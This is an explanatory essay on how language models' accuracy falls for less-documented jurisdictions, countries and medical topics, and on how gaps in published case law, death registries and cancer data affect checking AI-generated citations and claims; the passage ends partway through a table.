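*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the paper reports evidence that the relationship is causal. Letting a model look up documents weakened this relationship. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimates that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on the rarest. That estimate assumed the models and training methods of 2022, so it is not a forecast for current ones.

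Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in law in *Large Legal Fictions*. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the American federal courts and asked three models from 2023 questions about them that legal databases could answer, such as who wrote an opinion. In the preprint, error rates ranged from 69 per cent (ChatGPT 3.5) to 88 per cent (Llama 2). *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a range starting at 58 per cent, for GPT-4.

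The models made the fewest errors about the Supreme Court and the most about district courts, where most litigants appear. The questions themselves may explain part of this difference. Only Supreme Court decisions appear in the U.S. Reports, so a model can infer the court from the citation, whereas a decision in the Federal Supplement could come from any of 94 district courts. Comparing only Supreme Court cases avoids that problem, and among them, errors became less common as a case's prominence in the citation network rose. For two of the three models, the error rate fell only slightly until the 90th percentile of prominence, then dropped sharply.

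Among the appeals courts, the models did best on the circuits that include New York and California and on the Federal Circuit, which hears patent cases. They tended to do worst on circuits in the middle of the country. Their results were only average on the D.C. Circuit, which many lawyers consider the most influential appeals court, so prominence did not always help.

### The same legal problems in three cities

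*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same practical legal problems in different places. Legal systems differ in size and structure, so tests drawn from each country's own statutes would not be comparable. The researchers took 100 posts from a Reddit legal advice forum, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic, and rewrote them as short scenarios without local terms. Three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) answered each question as though the problem had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to name a law, give the exact provision and summarise it.

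Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers assessed the most frequent answer, for a total of 900 assessed answers. Two qualified lawyers looked up the cited provisions online and compared them with the summaries. On the 201 answers that both lawyers marked, their agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.66). They counted an error as minor if the summary was right in most essentials, for example if the reference was one subsection off. In one major error, about a defendant in Sydney who flees before trial, the model described a court's power to issue an arrest warrant but cited a provision that lets offenders challenge the loss of their parole.

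| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| Major error | 24% | 37% | 46% |
| Any error, employment questions | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| Any error, housing questions | 55% | 61% | 79% |
| Different laws cited | 37 | 78 | 62 |

The differences between places are larger than chance would explain. GPT-4o made major errors in 13 per cent of its Los Angeles answers but in about 40 per cent of those for London and Sydney. The overall rates count 86 replies, most of them from Gemini, as free of error because they said that no written law applied. Without those 86 replies, the rates for the three cities are 50, 61 and 68 per cent.

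Only 0.5 per cent of answers cited a law that did not exist. A checker who looked only for the statute's title would have caught about 1 per cent of the errors. To find the rest, someone had to read the provision itself, which the lawyers could do because all three places publish their laws online.

In the Sydney answers, 39 per cent of the 33 that cited the Fair Work Act, a federal statute that applies throughout Australia, contained an error. All 32 that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales, were wrong. The subject may explain part of this difference, since housing questions produced more errors than employment questions in every city. But that gap was 37 percentage points in Sydney, compared with 12 or 13 in Los Angeles and London. The errors are hard to attribute to a general weakness in Australian law, because the models did slightly better on employment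 questions for Sydney than for Los Angeles. This suggests that the models are less reliable on state law than on federal law.

Curran and colleagues did not try to establish a cause, and they had no access to the training data. They suggest that a larger jurisdiction generates more web pages about its laws. California has 39 million people, compared with 8 million in New South Wales. The arrangement of the law may matter too. California covers family matters in a single code, while England uses several Acts, so each California code may appear more often in the training text. That could help explain the low error rate for Los Angeles, but not why models made fewer errors about London than Sydney, even though London has more laws to keep apart. If size is the cause, smaller jurisdictions should have even higher error rates, as Curran and colleagues expect, but their study covers only three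 large English-speaking cities.

The study also found that the more of a model's ten answers matched word for word, the less likely the answer was to be wrong. The rank correlation was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, so checking for repetition could help flag doubtful answers.

### Facts about countries

Several tests compare models' accuracy across countries or regions. WorldBench (2024) uses World Bank statistics to ask the same questions about different countries. According to *BRoverbs* (2025), it found notably higher error rates for lower-income countries, particularly in Sub-Saharan Africa. *TiEBe* (2025) asked more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions and found that models recalled events better for countries with higher national income and more schooling. Wealth doesn't fully explain the differences. In *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists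 of facts drawn from Wikipedia, models did worst on African and Asian content, but South America was among the regions where they did best. North American content makes up 78 per cent of that test, so a model can get a good overall score while doing badly on Africa.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on the same 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the fertility rate, for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. When asked in English, the models averaged 49 to 50 per cent accuracy for the two richer countries and 20 per cent for Nigeria. The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored 66 to 79 per cent on British and American statistics but only 28 or 29 per cent on Nigerian ones. Asking in Nigerian languages lowered the scores further, though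 by much less than the difference between countries.

These accuracy scores count a refusal as a wrong answer. A model that declined to give Nigeria's fertility rate would score the same as one that invented a figure, so the results show a gap in knowledge but not how often the models hallucinated. The answers to 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions also come from one survey report, so a model that had memorised that report would have done very well.

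Models scored almost the same on American and British statistics, although the United States has a much larger online presence. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that a country's online prominence cannot be the cause of the Nigerian gap. Their result counts against any simple rule that doubling the amount of text greatly reduces errors. But it is compatible with the once-seen argument if both countries' official statistics are already so widely repeated that further mentions add little.

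Afolabi and colleagues also tested their best model on all 54 African countries, in English only. It correctly answered 96 per cent of questions about culture and 98 per cent of those about politics, but only 26 per cent of those about statistics. A model can therefore be reliable on a country's culture and politics but not on its official figures, so the kind of fact may matter as much as the country in deciding how far to trust an answer.

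### Whether the gap has narrowed

Newer models are more accurate overall, but the evidence on obscure facts is mixed. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) tested models on long answers about rivers, disasters and cars. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 for well-known subjects and between 0.50 and 0.63 for rare ones. Two smaller models, from the Llama and Qwen families, scored about twice as high on well-known subjects as on rare ones. The test found no clear geographic bias. This seems to conflict with the results for Nigeria, but the difference in subject matter may explain it, since facts about a river are a different kind of record from a national health survey.

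*Beyond Questions* (2026) measures a model's errors separately from the facts it leaves out. It groups subjects by how many statements Wikidata, a public database of facts, holds about them. In this test, GPT-5.4 mostly gave less information about obscure subjects rather than more false information. It produced 24 per cent of the known facts about subjects with fewer than 20 statements and 39 per cent for those with 50 or more. About 76 per cent of its output was correct for the first group and 79 per cent for the second. The share of DeepSeek V3.2's statements that were correct differed more, at 51 per cent for the least documented subjects and 63 per cent for the most documented. Every subject in the test has a Wikidata entry, so the results do not extend to subjects missing from such databases.

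In legal drafting, error rates have not fallen steadily. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested eight generations of ChatGPT on the same 92 drafting tasks. Fabricated citations fell from around 25 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 1.23 per cent with the early GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cite less famous cases. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations elsewhere, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. The GPT-4o family cited the least known cases but included the models with the lowest fabrication rates, so a model can cite lesser-known cases without fabricating more citations.

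None of these tests repeats the comparison of Los Angeles, London and Sydney with a 2026 model. The closest is in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, where Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for three income limits in Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. The limits vary across the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Between 21 and 68 per cent of answers were correct, depending on the model and the limit. The models had no search tools and did little or no reasoning, so a chatbot in ordinary use might do better. Feng does not report whether the models made more errors about small states than large ones.

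Some of the wrong answers were other states' limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, gave the limit for infants in New Mexico as 405 per cent of the federal poverty level, which is New York's limit. Such an error is easy to miss because anyone who searches for the figure will find it in an official table. GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's figure both times it was asked in 25 of 153 combinations of state and limit, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 10. A cruder count of every repeated wrong answer that matched some other state would have given 47 and 37, but many of those answers also matched a figure that the right state had used in an earlier year or under another way of calculating the limit. Feng could distinguish another state's figure from the right state's old one only because official data books listed each state's limits for every year since 2018.

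## Checking legal citations where law reports are incomplete or sold

Case law rarely has a complete official list like the data books Feng used for Medicaid limits. To check a citation, a lawyer searches collections that governments, charities and publishers have assembled from whatever the courts released. The result depends on which cases reached those collections and which collections the lawyer can afford.

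### How a judgment becomes searchable

Before a case can be reported, the judge has to give reasons that someone can write down. In Australia, according to the University of Queensland's *How Cases are Published*, magistrates' courts rarely produce written decisions, and jury trials don't have to. If a judge gives reasons aloud, someone has to pay for a transcript. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *South Africa* (2026), Jakkie Wessels, who heads the regional courts of Limpopo province, describes transcription services as expensive.

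The court then has to release the text, and an editor may select it for a series of law reports, usually because it seems significant. Judgments published in such a series are called reported, and all others are unreported. How easily a checker can find an unreported judgment varies by country. Australian courts first put almost all their decisions online as unreported judgments, so a checker can usually read them for free. In Nigeria, lawyers who did not take part in a case may be unable to obtain an unreported High Court ruling from it.

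The form of a citation also affects who can look it up. Neutral citations, which the courts themselves assign, work in any database. The one given for *El Gendi*, [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin), consists of a year, an abbreviation for the High Court of England and Wales, a running number and the part of the court that heard the case. Because the numbers run in sequence, a number far above the last one issued that year must be wrong, even if the database has large gaps. A report citation such as 2014 (3) SA 551 points to page 551 of the third volume of the South African Law Reports for 2014, so the checker needs the book or a subscription. Commercial publishers also assign their own numbers to judgments, and these numbers are useful mainly to their subscribers.

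A paid subscription helps with only some of these gaps. It gives a checker access to judgments that a publisher holds and the free sites lack, but not to rulings that nobody transcribed or that the judge never sent to anyone.

### How much of English case law is free

England and Wales have two large free collections of judgments. A charity runs BAILII, the older one, and the National Archives runs Find Case Law, the official database. Hoadley, Tomlinson and colleagues (2022), in *How public is public law?*, measured BAILII's coverage of the Administrative Court, which reviews the decisions of public bodies. Of the 5,408 judgments from 2015 to 2020 that vLex, a commercial database, held from that court, BAILII had 3,001, or 55 per cent. Hoadley and colleagues presume that only subscribers can read the other 2,407. The Law Gazette reports that the biggest gap appeared to be in judgments given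 orally.

Find Case Law opened in April 2022. ICLR's *Publication of listed judgments* compared the courts' daily lists of cases due for judgment with what the database published in its first year. The Law Gazette reported that about 20 per cent of the expected judgments were missing, having earlier reported that more than a quarter were missing over the first three months. Legal Futures' *High Court judges "failing to send judgments for publication"* gives the main cause as judges not sending their judgments to the National Archives, a problem most noticeable in the High Court. However, ICLR found that the service was largely achieving its aim of publishing new judgments on the day or soon after.

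The table applies the failed-search formula using measured coverage from those figures. It keeps the earlier assumption that 10 per cent of citations are fabricated, and also assumes that the checker searches only the free database.

| Court and free database | Share of judgments found | Chance that a missing citation is fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative Court, 2015–2020, on BAILII | 55% | 20% |
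| Senior courts and tribunals, Find Case Law's first year | about 80% | 36% |
| Court of Appeal (Civil Division), searched on the day of judgment | 91% | 55% |
| Court of Appeal (Civil Division), searched later | 97% | 79% |
| Family Division, searched on the day of judgment | 26% | 13% |

An English lawyer who can't find a civil appeal decision has good reason to doubt that it exists, but a 2017 Administrative Court ruling missing from BAILII probably does exist. Waiting can help, since a second search some weeks later would have found two thirds of the Court of Appeal judgments that were missing at first. The Family Division publishes slowly, perhaps because its judgments need stricter checks to protect the identities of the people in them.

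The true coverage may be lower than these percentages. Hoadley and colleagues could count only judgments that vLex held, and ICLR only those that appeared in a court list, so both studies miss any oral ruling that reached neither source. Find Case Law's coverage has grown since 2023, but for judgments before April 2022 it drew on existing sources, including BAILII, and may share some of their gaps.

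Coverage is poorer for the lower courts. The National Archives' *Courts and coverage* warns that the service does not routinely receive judgments from the Crown Courts, County Courts or magistrates' courts. These courts also hardly feature in Matthew Lee's list of false citations in the United Kingdom. When the list reached 100 entries in October, Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally assigned 24 per cent to the Employment Tribunal, 21 per cent to the First-tier Tribunal and 17 per cent to the High Court. He assigned 5 per cent to the County Court and none to the Crown Courts or magistrates' courts. These low figures are more likely due to unpublished judgments than to an absence of invented cases.

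### False citations that a free search would have exposed

The Crown Prosecution Service cited an imaginary precedent, *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, in its decision to continue a case against a boy. The precedent was easy to check because a neutral citation identifies only one judgment and can be looked up in a free official database. A search for "R v J" alone can return several real cases, since English courts often reduce a child's name to an initial. The boy's lawyers could not look up the citation until they had the prosecutor's written record, more than five months after she made it.

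Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the prosecutor said in a witness statement of 15 October that the citation was an error and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a House of Lords decision of 2009. The boy's lawyers, who had first asked whether the cited case existed, now asked whether the new one supported the claim, and replied that the principles in her record could not be found in it either. The judges thought the explanation unsatisfactory but did not need to resolve the point. They held that what mattered was whether the principles themselves were wrong in law. The boy's counsel accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others. A false citation can therefore be attached to a correct statement of law, and catching it may not change the result.

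Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* describes an extradition appeal in which prosecutors cited two non-existent authorities in their written grounds in 2025. Junior counsel repeated them in a second document. The court had both documents when it considered whether to let the appeal proceed, and nobody noticed the error. Junior counsel later raised doubts internally, shortly before the other side did, and the prosecution's written argument of February 2026 dropped the cases without explaining why. That summer, the Crown Prosecution Service told the High Court that this was an isolated incident, according to the Law Gazette. It blamed a human failure to verify the authorities, which generative AI may have produced. When the court ruled in July, the record citing *R v J* was already three months old.

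A trial judge in the American state of Georgia issued an order that relied on two invented cases. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia reviewed a divorce that a husband had obtained after notifying his wife only by a published notice. The wife, who had moved to Texas, asked the trial court to reopen the case, saying he had not tried hard enough to find her. The court refused in an order that the husband's lawyer appeared to have written. The lawyer had already cited the same two fictitious cases in a written response. The appeal judges made no finding about how the cases got into the order.

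The wife's side pointed out the problem on appeal. The husband's lawyer did not address it, and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were either invented or irrelevant. One was a supposed 2009 Georgia Supreme Court decision, *Johnson v. Johnson*, cited to support a claim for legal fees. The judges searched for it by name, citation and supposed holding, and found nothing. The holding would also have been wrong, because Georgia's courts had said for more than 30 years that the statute in question does not cover the cost of appeals.

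Georgia's case law is well indexed, and any of these searches would have been quick. The order stood because a judge accepted one party's draft without looking up the cases it cited. Only the wife, whom the order harmed, had a strong reason to check. She filed her petition in October 2023 and did not win the right to a new hearing until June 2025. She had supplied no transcript of the original hearing, and without one a Georgia appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The false citations were visible in the order itself, and that was enough to rebut the presumption.

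### South Africa and Kenya

South African judges can search free and paid collections, but nobody has measured how complete these are in the way Hoadley and colleagues did for England. vLex, a paid service, advertises more than 80,000 South African cases, supplied by Juta, the country's largest legal publisher. Readers can't tell from that figure how many judgments are missing. SAFLII, a free database, covers the same courts.

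*Lawyers are Safe from the AI Invasion—For Now!* (Singh and Ncube, 2026) describes how a judge in Pietermaritzburg used several of these sources in *Mavundla*, a dispute over the suspension of a local mayor. The mayor's lawyers had cited nine cases in a supplementary notice. While writing the judgment, the judge noticed that the citation for one, *Pieterse v The Public Protector*, was wrong, and found no such case in the South African Law Reports, the All South African Law Reports or SAFLII. Three more could not be found either. The judge then asked two of the court's law researchers to look for all nine. They found that only two existed, one of them under an incorrect citation.

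The judge also asked ChatGPT about one of the citations, and it wrongly confirmed that the case was real, according to the law firm Michalsons. A judge who relied only on that answer would have accepted a fabricated case.

Failing to find seven of nine cited cases is much stronger evidence than failing to find one, but how much stronger depends on what share of real judgments the sources hold. If together they hold 80 per cent and the gaps fall at random, the chance of missing at least seven of nine real cases is about 3 in 10,000. At 40 per cent coverage, it is 23 per cent. The gaps are not random, however, because a lawyer who works mainly in one poorly reported court will cite many of its decisions. A judge in a country with thin reports could therefore fail to find most of a lawyer's genuine authorities.

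The judge in *Mavundla* tested the citations by adjourning so that the lawyers could produce the cases, and they could not. Counsel had explained that an articled clerk, a trainee at the law firm, supplied the references, and the clerk turned out to have drafted the whole notice. The court ordered the firm to pay for the extra hearings and referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates the profession.

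In an earlier South African case, *Parker v Forsyth* (2023), the plaintiff's attorneys took thirteen cases from ChatGPT to support an argument that a body corporate, the association of owners in a shared building, can be sued for defamation. The two sides corresponded at length about these cases before the hearing. The magistrate accepted that the attorneys had not meant to mislead anyone, but recognised that the other side would have spent considerable time looking for cases that did not exist. The court thought the attorneys' embarrassment was probably punishment enough, but Singh and Ncube think they got off lightly.

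Restricting a tool to local law did not prevent false citations. In a dispute over a diamond-refining licence, counsel used Legal Genius, a subscription service that claimed to be "exclusively trained on South African legal judgments and legislation". It produced citations that counsel accepted were hallucinations. Smit (2025) records in *Northbound Processing v. SA Diamond Regulator* that the senior barrister gave the written argument only a "sense-check" before filing. He had thought its propositions too well established to need authority. That is a natural reason not to look up a citation, so false cases cited for familiar law are the least likely to be checked.

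Justice Isaac Lenaola of Kenya's Supreme Court, who chairs the judiciary's innovation committee, told a conference about a case he had read about in which lawyers used AI to prepare a filing. TechCabal's *Kenya's Supreme Court warns against AI use after lawyers submit fake citations* quotes him as saying that "the language was beautiful". He said the judge cross-referenced the authorities and found that every one was fictitious. The article names neither the case nor the court. Kenya's public law reporter, the National Council for Law Reporting, publishes judgments free online as Kenya Law, so a judge there can make this check without a subscription. Lenaola advised judges and lawyers to avoid AI until the judiciary issues guidelines.

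### Nigeria's commercial law reports

Nigeria has 36 states, each of which makes its own laws, but it has no official series of law reports. Commercial publishers produce the reports instead. Memess, in *Nigeria*, a guide to the holdings of the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, counts more than 70 Nigerian series in the institute's library. Many cover short periods, including state court reports for Abuja from 1992 to 1993, for Delta State from 1996 alone, and for Rivers State from 1970 to 1976 and 1980. The library's set of selected judgments from the High Court of Lagos State stops in 1990 and is incomplete.

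A checker with a Nigerian citation therefore has to work out which series might have printed the case and then gain access to that series. The best known is the Nigerian Weekly Law Reports, which has been in print since 1985 and advertises more than 50,000 cases online. Its website lists these prices:

| Plan | Price | Price per month |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | ₦1,700 | about ₦7,400 |
| Monthly | ₦4,250 | ₦4,250 |
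| Quarterly | ₦12,750 | ₦4,250 |
| Bi-annual (taken as six months) | ₦22,950 | ₦3,825 |

A law firm that checks citations every day can spread this cost over hundreds of searches. Someone without a lawyer must pay ₦1,700 to check a single case, and a failed search is only weak evidence that the case doesn't exist, because it may be in another series. Each additional commercial database requires another subscription. In *Legal Research without Barriers*, Alabi (2025) names three more, LawPavilion, Legalpedia and Compulaw, and reports that such services are often too expensive for law students and even for law libraries.

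The main free alternative, NigeriaLII, contains selected judgments, although it belongs to a group of free legal information institutes that aim to publish them all. Laws.Africa's *principles of law publication*, a guide for their editors, states that an institute publishes every judgment within 24 hours, whether or not anyone considers it worth reporting. Institutes can only do this if courts hand over their judgments, and even English judges with an official portal have not always done so.

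False citations have already reached Nigerian courts. The Guardian Nigeria's *Fashola, CJN, others warn against AI-generated fake judgments* (2025) reports that Babatunde Fashola, a former governor of Lagos State, expressed concern about a growing trend of lawyers citing judgments that AI had invented. He was speaking at an event to mark the 40th anniversary of the Weekly Law Reports. Fashola gave no count, and the gaps in the law reports would make one hard to compile.

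### Real judgments that look invented

Poor coverage should also produce the opposite error, where a court or an opponent treats a genuine unreported judgment as a fabrication. Documented examples are hard to find, partly because of how courts handle doubtful citations. In *Mavundla*, the judge asked counsel for the citation of a case called *Burgers*. Counsel could not provide it and stopped relying on the case. *Burgers* did not exist, but a lawyer who remembered a real ruling and had no copy might have done the same, and the court's record would be identical. Lee's list includes disputed entries, and he cautions that inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI. The list covers suspected false citations, so a genuine case that a lawyer quietly dropped is unlikely to appear in it.

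If an English lawyer cited 100 real Administrative Court judgments at random from those Hoadley and colleagues studied, an opponent using only BAILII would fail to find about 45. Most lawyers would not assume that the missing cases were all fake, and a commercial search would find them. But an opponent without a subscription cannot tell a paywalled case from an invented one, and lawyers now have more reason to be suspicious than they did in 2020.

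A wrong citation number can have the same effect. One of the two real cases in *Mavundla* had an incorrect citation, so a search by citation alone would have found only the other. Parties are most at risk when their best authority comes from a court that publishes little, such as a County Court in England or a state High Court in Nigeria. A court that rejected every citation it could not find would put them at a disadvantage even if they had never used a chatbot.

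### Who pays for the remedies

Publishing more judgments at public expense helps everyone who later checks a citation, including people without lawyers. In England, one of the cheapest improvements is for judges to send the National Archives the judgments they have already written. Publishing oral rulings costs more because someone has to transcribe them and the judge has to approve the text. Publication can also harm the people a judgment describes, so some courts need time to remove names.

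Where governments do not pay, charities and individual lawyers have published some court records themselves. The CLEEN Foundation, a Nigerian organisation, sends trained data collectors to gather court documents in corruption and financial crime cases and puts them online. HURIDOCS's *Nigeria Court Digitisation Project* describes the resulting database, which users can filter by court, state, date and case status. The Nigerian Privacy Law Report, launched by the lawyer Olumide Babalola, is a free electronic series of unreported High Court decisions on privacy and data protection. A privacy lawyer may now be able to read a High Court ruling that she could not check before, but neither project helps with a land dispute or a divorce. BusinessDay says the privacy series is quarterly, so a recent decision may be missing for up to three months. Both projects also depend on somebody continuing to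 fund or run them.

Courts can instead require the person who cites a case to check it. The High Court in London held in *Ayinde* that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even when somebody else did the research, just as they must answer for a trainee's work. Smit adopted the same principles for South Africa within a month. The rule is fair only if lawyers can access those sources. South Africa's Legal Practice Council offers practitioners a free law library for this purpose, its spokesman says in DW's *South African lawyers call for rules for AI use in court* (2025). A Nigerian lawyer under the same duty might need several subscriptions to meet it.

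A duty to attach copies of authorities works better where records are thin, because a lawyer who has read a case should already have its text. In the earlier example with 40 per cent coverage, the checker needed about 130 hours to follow up 100 citations. If the citing lawyers could attach each of the 90 genuine judgments in five minutes, they would spend seven and a half hours, and the ten citations without a copy would be easy to spot. The court could also fairly consider a genuine but unreported ruling. The judges in *Mavundla* and *Parker* did much the same when they told the lawyers to find the cases they had cited.

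Copies of opinions can also be fake. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers submitted entire opinions that ChatGPT had written and kept defending them after the judge questioned whether they existed. In a country with few online records, a court might therefore ask for a copy stamped by the issuing registry, or at least a case number that the registry can confirm. This adds expense and delay, so it makes sense to reserve it for citations that an ordinary search cannot find and that the outcome depends on.

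Requiring a lawyer to certify that every authority exists is easy but probably achieves little. Lawyers in all these cases already had a duty not to mislead the court, and a lawyer who has not looked up a case can sign a certificate as easily as one who has. A signature does make it harder to blame a trainee or a chatbot afterwards. Penalties for breaching such duties vary. In Georgia, the appeal court fined the husband's lawyer $2,500, the most its rules allowed.

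Professional duties also do not apply to most of the people in Lee's list. He provisionally classifies 64 per cent of the entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer, and 18 per cent as involving lawyers or their firms. These proportions describe only the cases he has collected, but they suggest that rules for lawyers cannot solve the problem alone. People without a lawyer usually have no legal licence to lose and often have no subscription to law reports, so a free database and a request to attach copies are likely to do more than the threat of discipline.

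Publishers can help by labelling what they have and have not reviewed. Lexis placed a notice at the top of its copy of the Court of Appeals of Georgia's opinion, saying that this was the first available text and that its editors had not yet reviewed it. Lexis promised to add material such as headnotes and an analysis of how other courts had treated the decision. The notice covered the whole opinion and did not identify any cited case as false. The judges listed the 11 bad citations from the husband's brief in an appendix. Anyone can read such an appendix for free and recognise the false cases if they come across them later, provided databases keep those cases clearly labelled when they copy the text.

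Judges need to check as well, as the Georgia order showed. South Africa's Office of the Chief Justice has released a draft policy that would require judicial officers to verify all AI output against authoritative sources. It would also require court filings to disclose any material use of generative AI and name the tool, which would show a checker where to look first. The South African government opened a separate draft national policy on AI for public comment on 10 April 2026, but the minister later withdrew it after it emerged that AI had generated the text and that some of its sources did not exist.

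## Checking medical claims where registries and guidelines are missing

Some medical claims are easy to check online, but for others nobody ever recorded the answer. A court clerk can confirm whether the court issued a ruling because courts record rulings as part of making them, whereas illnesses and deaths can happen without anyone recording them.

### Three claims about one patient

Suppose a nurse in a Kenyan clinic asks a language model about a child with leukaemia. The model replies that vincristine, a common drug for the disease, can damage nerves. It adds that 45 per cent of Kenyan children with leukaemia survive for three years, and that national guidelines recommend a particular antibiotic if the child develops a fever.

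The vincristine claim is a general medical finding. The drug affects nerves the same way in Kenya as elsewhere, so a checker can settle the claim with any pharmacology textbook, despite gaps in Kenya's records.

Settling the survival claim would require registering the children who develop leukaemia across the country and finding out which of them are alive three years later. Medical Brief, a South African medical news service, summarises a study that estimated survival from registries, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. Three-year survival for leukaemia was 30.4 per cent in Kenya (95 per cent confidence interval 12.4 to 50.6) and 89.5 per cent in Puerto Rico (83.8 to 93.2). The model's 45 per cent falls inside the Kenyan interval, so the checker can neither confirm it nor call it false, though the same figure for Puerto Rico would clearly be wrong. Even the wide Kenyan interval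 allows only for chance among the children whom the registries recorded. Children who die at home without a diagnosis are missing from both the estimate and the interval. According to the study, registry coverage varies and the results may not reflect national survival.

The antibiotic claim concerns local practice, and checking it requires several sources. The current edition of the guideline gives the health ministry's recommendation, the medicines regulator's register shows whether the country licenses the drug, and the pharmacist knows whether the clinic has any. Whether local bacteria still respond to the drug is another population fact, and only a laboratory that tests samples from local patients can establish it. Without such a laboratory, the checker can confirm that the guideline recommends the antibiotic but not that it will work.

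### Deaths without a recorded cause

The World Health Organization (WHO) collects causes of death from its member states. According to WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026), an estimated 61 million people died in 2023, and countries reported about 21 million of those deaths with a cause. Many of the reported causes were too vague to use or lacked a detailed code, so only about 12 million deaths, or one in five of all deaths that year, had a meaningful cause on record. Between 2019 and 2023, 91 per cent of high-income countries sent WHO cause-of-death data, compared with 8 per cent of low-income countries.

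WHO also rates the quality of each state's data. A high rating requires at least five years of reports, with a meaningful cause registered for an average of at least 80 per cent of all deaths. These are the ratings for 2013 to 2023:

| WHO region | Member states | High quality | Very low quality or no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 47 | 1 | 43 |
| Americas | 35 | 19 | 3 |
| South-East Asia | 10 | 0 | 7 |
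| European | 53 | 35 | 2 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 21 | 2 | 8 |
| Western Pacific | 28 | 7 | 13 |
| World | 194 | 64 | 76 |

A judgment in a legal database is genuine even if other judgments are missing, but a death rate is calculated from all deaths, so missing records can make the rate wrong. Suppose 1,000 people die in a district and doctors certify the cause for only 300 of them, all in hospital, attributing 60 deaths, or 20 per cent, to malaria. If none of the other 700 people died of malaria, the true share is 6 per cent, and if all of them did, it is 76 per cent. If doctors had certified 950 deaths and found the same 20 per cent, the true share would be between 19 and 24 per cent. An epidemiologist can narrow the wider range, but only by making assumptions about the 700 uncertified deaths. WHO urges similar caution about the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where a pilot project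 codes causes of death in hospitals but most people die elsewhere.

Where registration is weak, governments often rely on household surveys and on verbal autopsies, in which an interviewer asks relatives about the symptoms before death and a doctor or a program infers the cause. WHO warns that these sources are usually periodic and that recent funding disruptions have affected major survey programmes. An old survey may therefore be the only source for checking a claim about this year's deaths.

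An official count can also mislead a checker. Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2023, but WHO's *World health statistics 2026 a visual summary* (2026) estimates that 22.1 million more people died in those years than expected from earlier trends. The larger figure includes people who died because the pandemic disrupted other health care. A checker who knew only the official count might reject an AI claim that the pandemic was linked to about 22 million deaths, even though that figure matches WHO's best estimate.

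### Cancer figures that come from models

A cancer registry tries to record every case in a defined population, often one city or province. According to The Cancer Atlas, high-quality registries covered 98 per cent of people in Northern America in 2010, 77 per cent in Oceania, 46 per cent in Europe, 8 per cent in South America, 7 per cent in Asia and 1 per cent in Africa. These figures are old, but large gaps remain. *IARC releases GLOBOCAN 2024* (2026), a news item from the Union for International Cancer Control, reports that only one country in three has high-quality data on new cases, and one in four has reliable data on cancer deaths.

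The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, nevertheless publishes GLOBOCAN estimates for 185 countries. *Incidence and mortality of breast cancer among adolescent and young adult women* explains that where a country has no reliable registry, IARC models new cases from national death statistics or extrapolates from neighbouring countries it assumes are similar. A country's published cancer rate may therefore not be based on any observations from that country.

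The Global Burden of Disease project publishes estimates that rival GLOBOCAN's. *Global trends in testicular and prostate cancer* explains that, for places with little or no registry data, the project uses a statistical model that draws on other places, other years and related factors such as smoking. A checker can compare the two sets of estimates but can't verify either. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates, because both use many of the same registries. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the Global Burden of Disease project gives an uncertainty interval with each estimate, while GLOBOCAN 2024 gives none for its counts of cases and deaths. *Global burden, geographic and sex disparities, and projections to 2050* notes this gap in an analysis of salivary gland cancer.

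Before checking a claim, it helps to rewrite it so that it names its source. A reader can check "GLOBOCAN estimates 5,000 new cases in this country" against the published table. If a model drops "GLOBOCAN estimates" and writes "This country had 5,000 new cases", there may be no record to check the claim against.

Checking an estimate takes care because published accounts of it can differ. UICC reports that new cancer cases will reach 34 million a year by 2050 on current trends, while *Accurate data as the foundation of equitable cancer control* (Washington, Moore and Ray-Coquard, 2026) gives 31.5 million. Both describe the GLOBOCAN 2024 release and start from 20.6 million cases in 2024. A checker who relied on either account alone would mark the other as wrong, and would need IARC's own publications to find out why they differ. Washington and colleagues add that the underlying data are least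 accurate in the regions where they expect cancer to grow fastest.

### References on well-studied and less-studied disorders

General medical findings are easier to check, but models still make more errors about topics with less written about them. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for six short literature reviews in June 2025. The reviews covered depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, in which people become preoccupied with flaws they perceive in their appearance. Each disorder had one general overview and one review of digital treatments. The researchers looked up all 176 references.

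| | Depression | Binge eating disorder | Body dysmorphic disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
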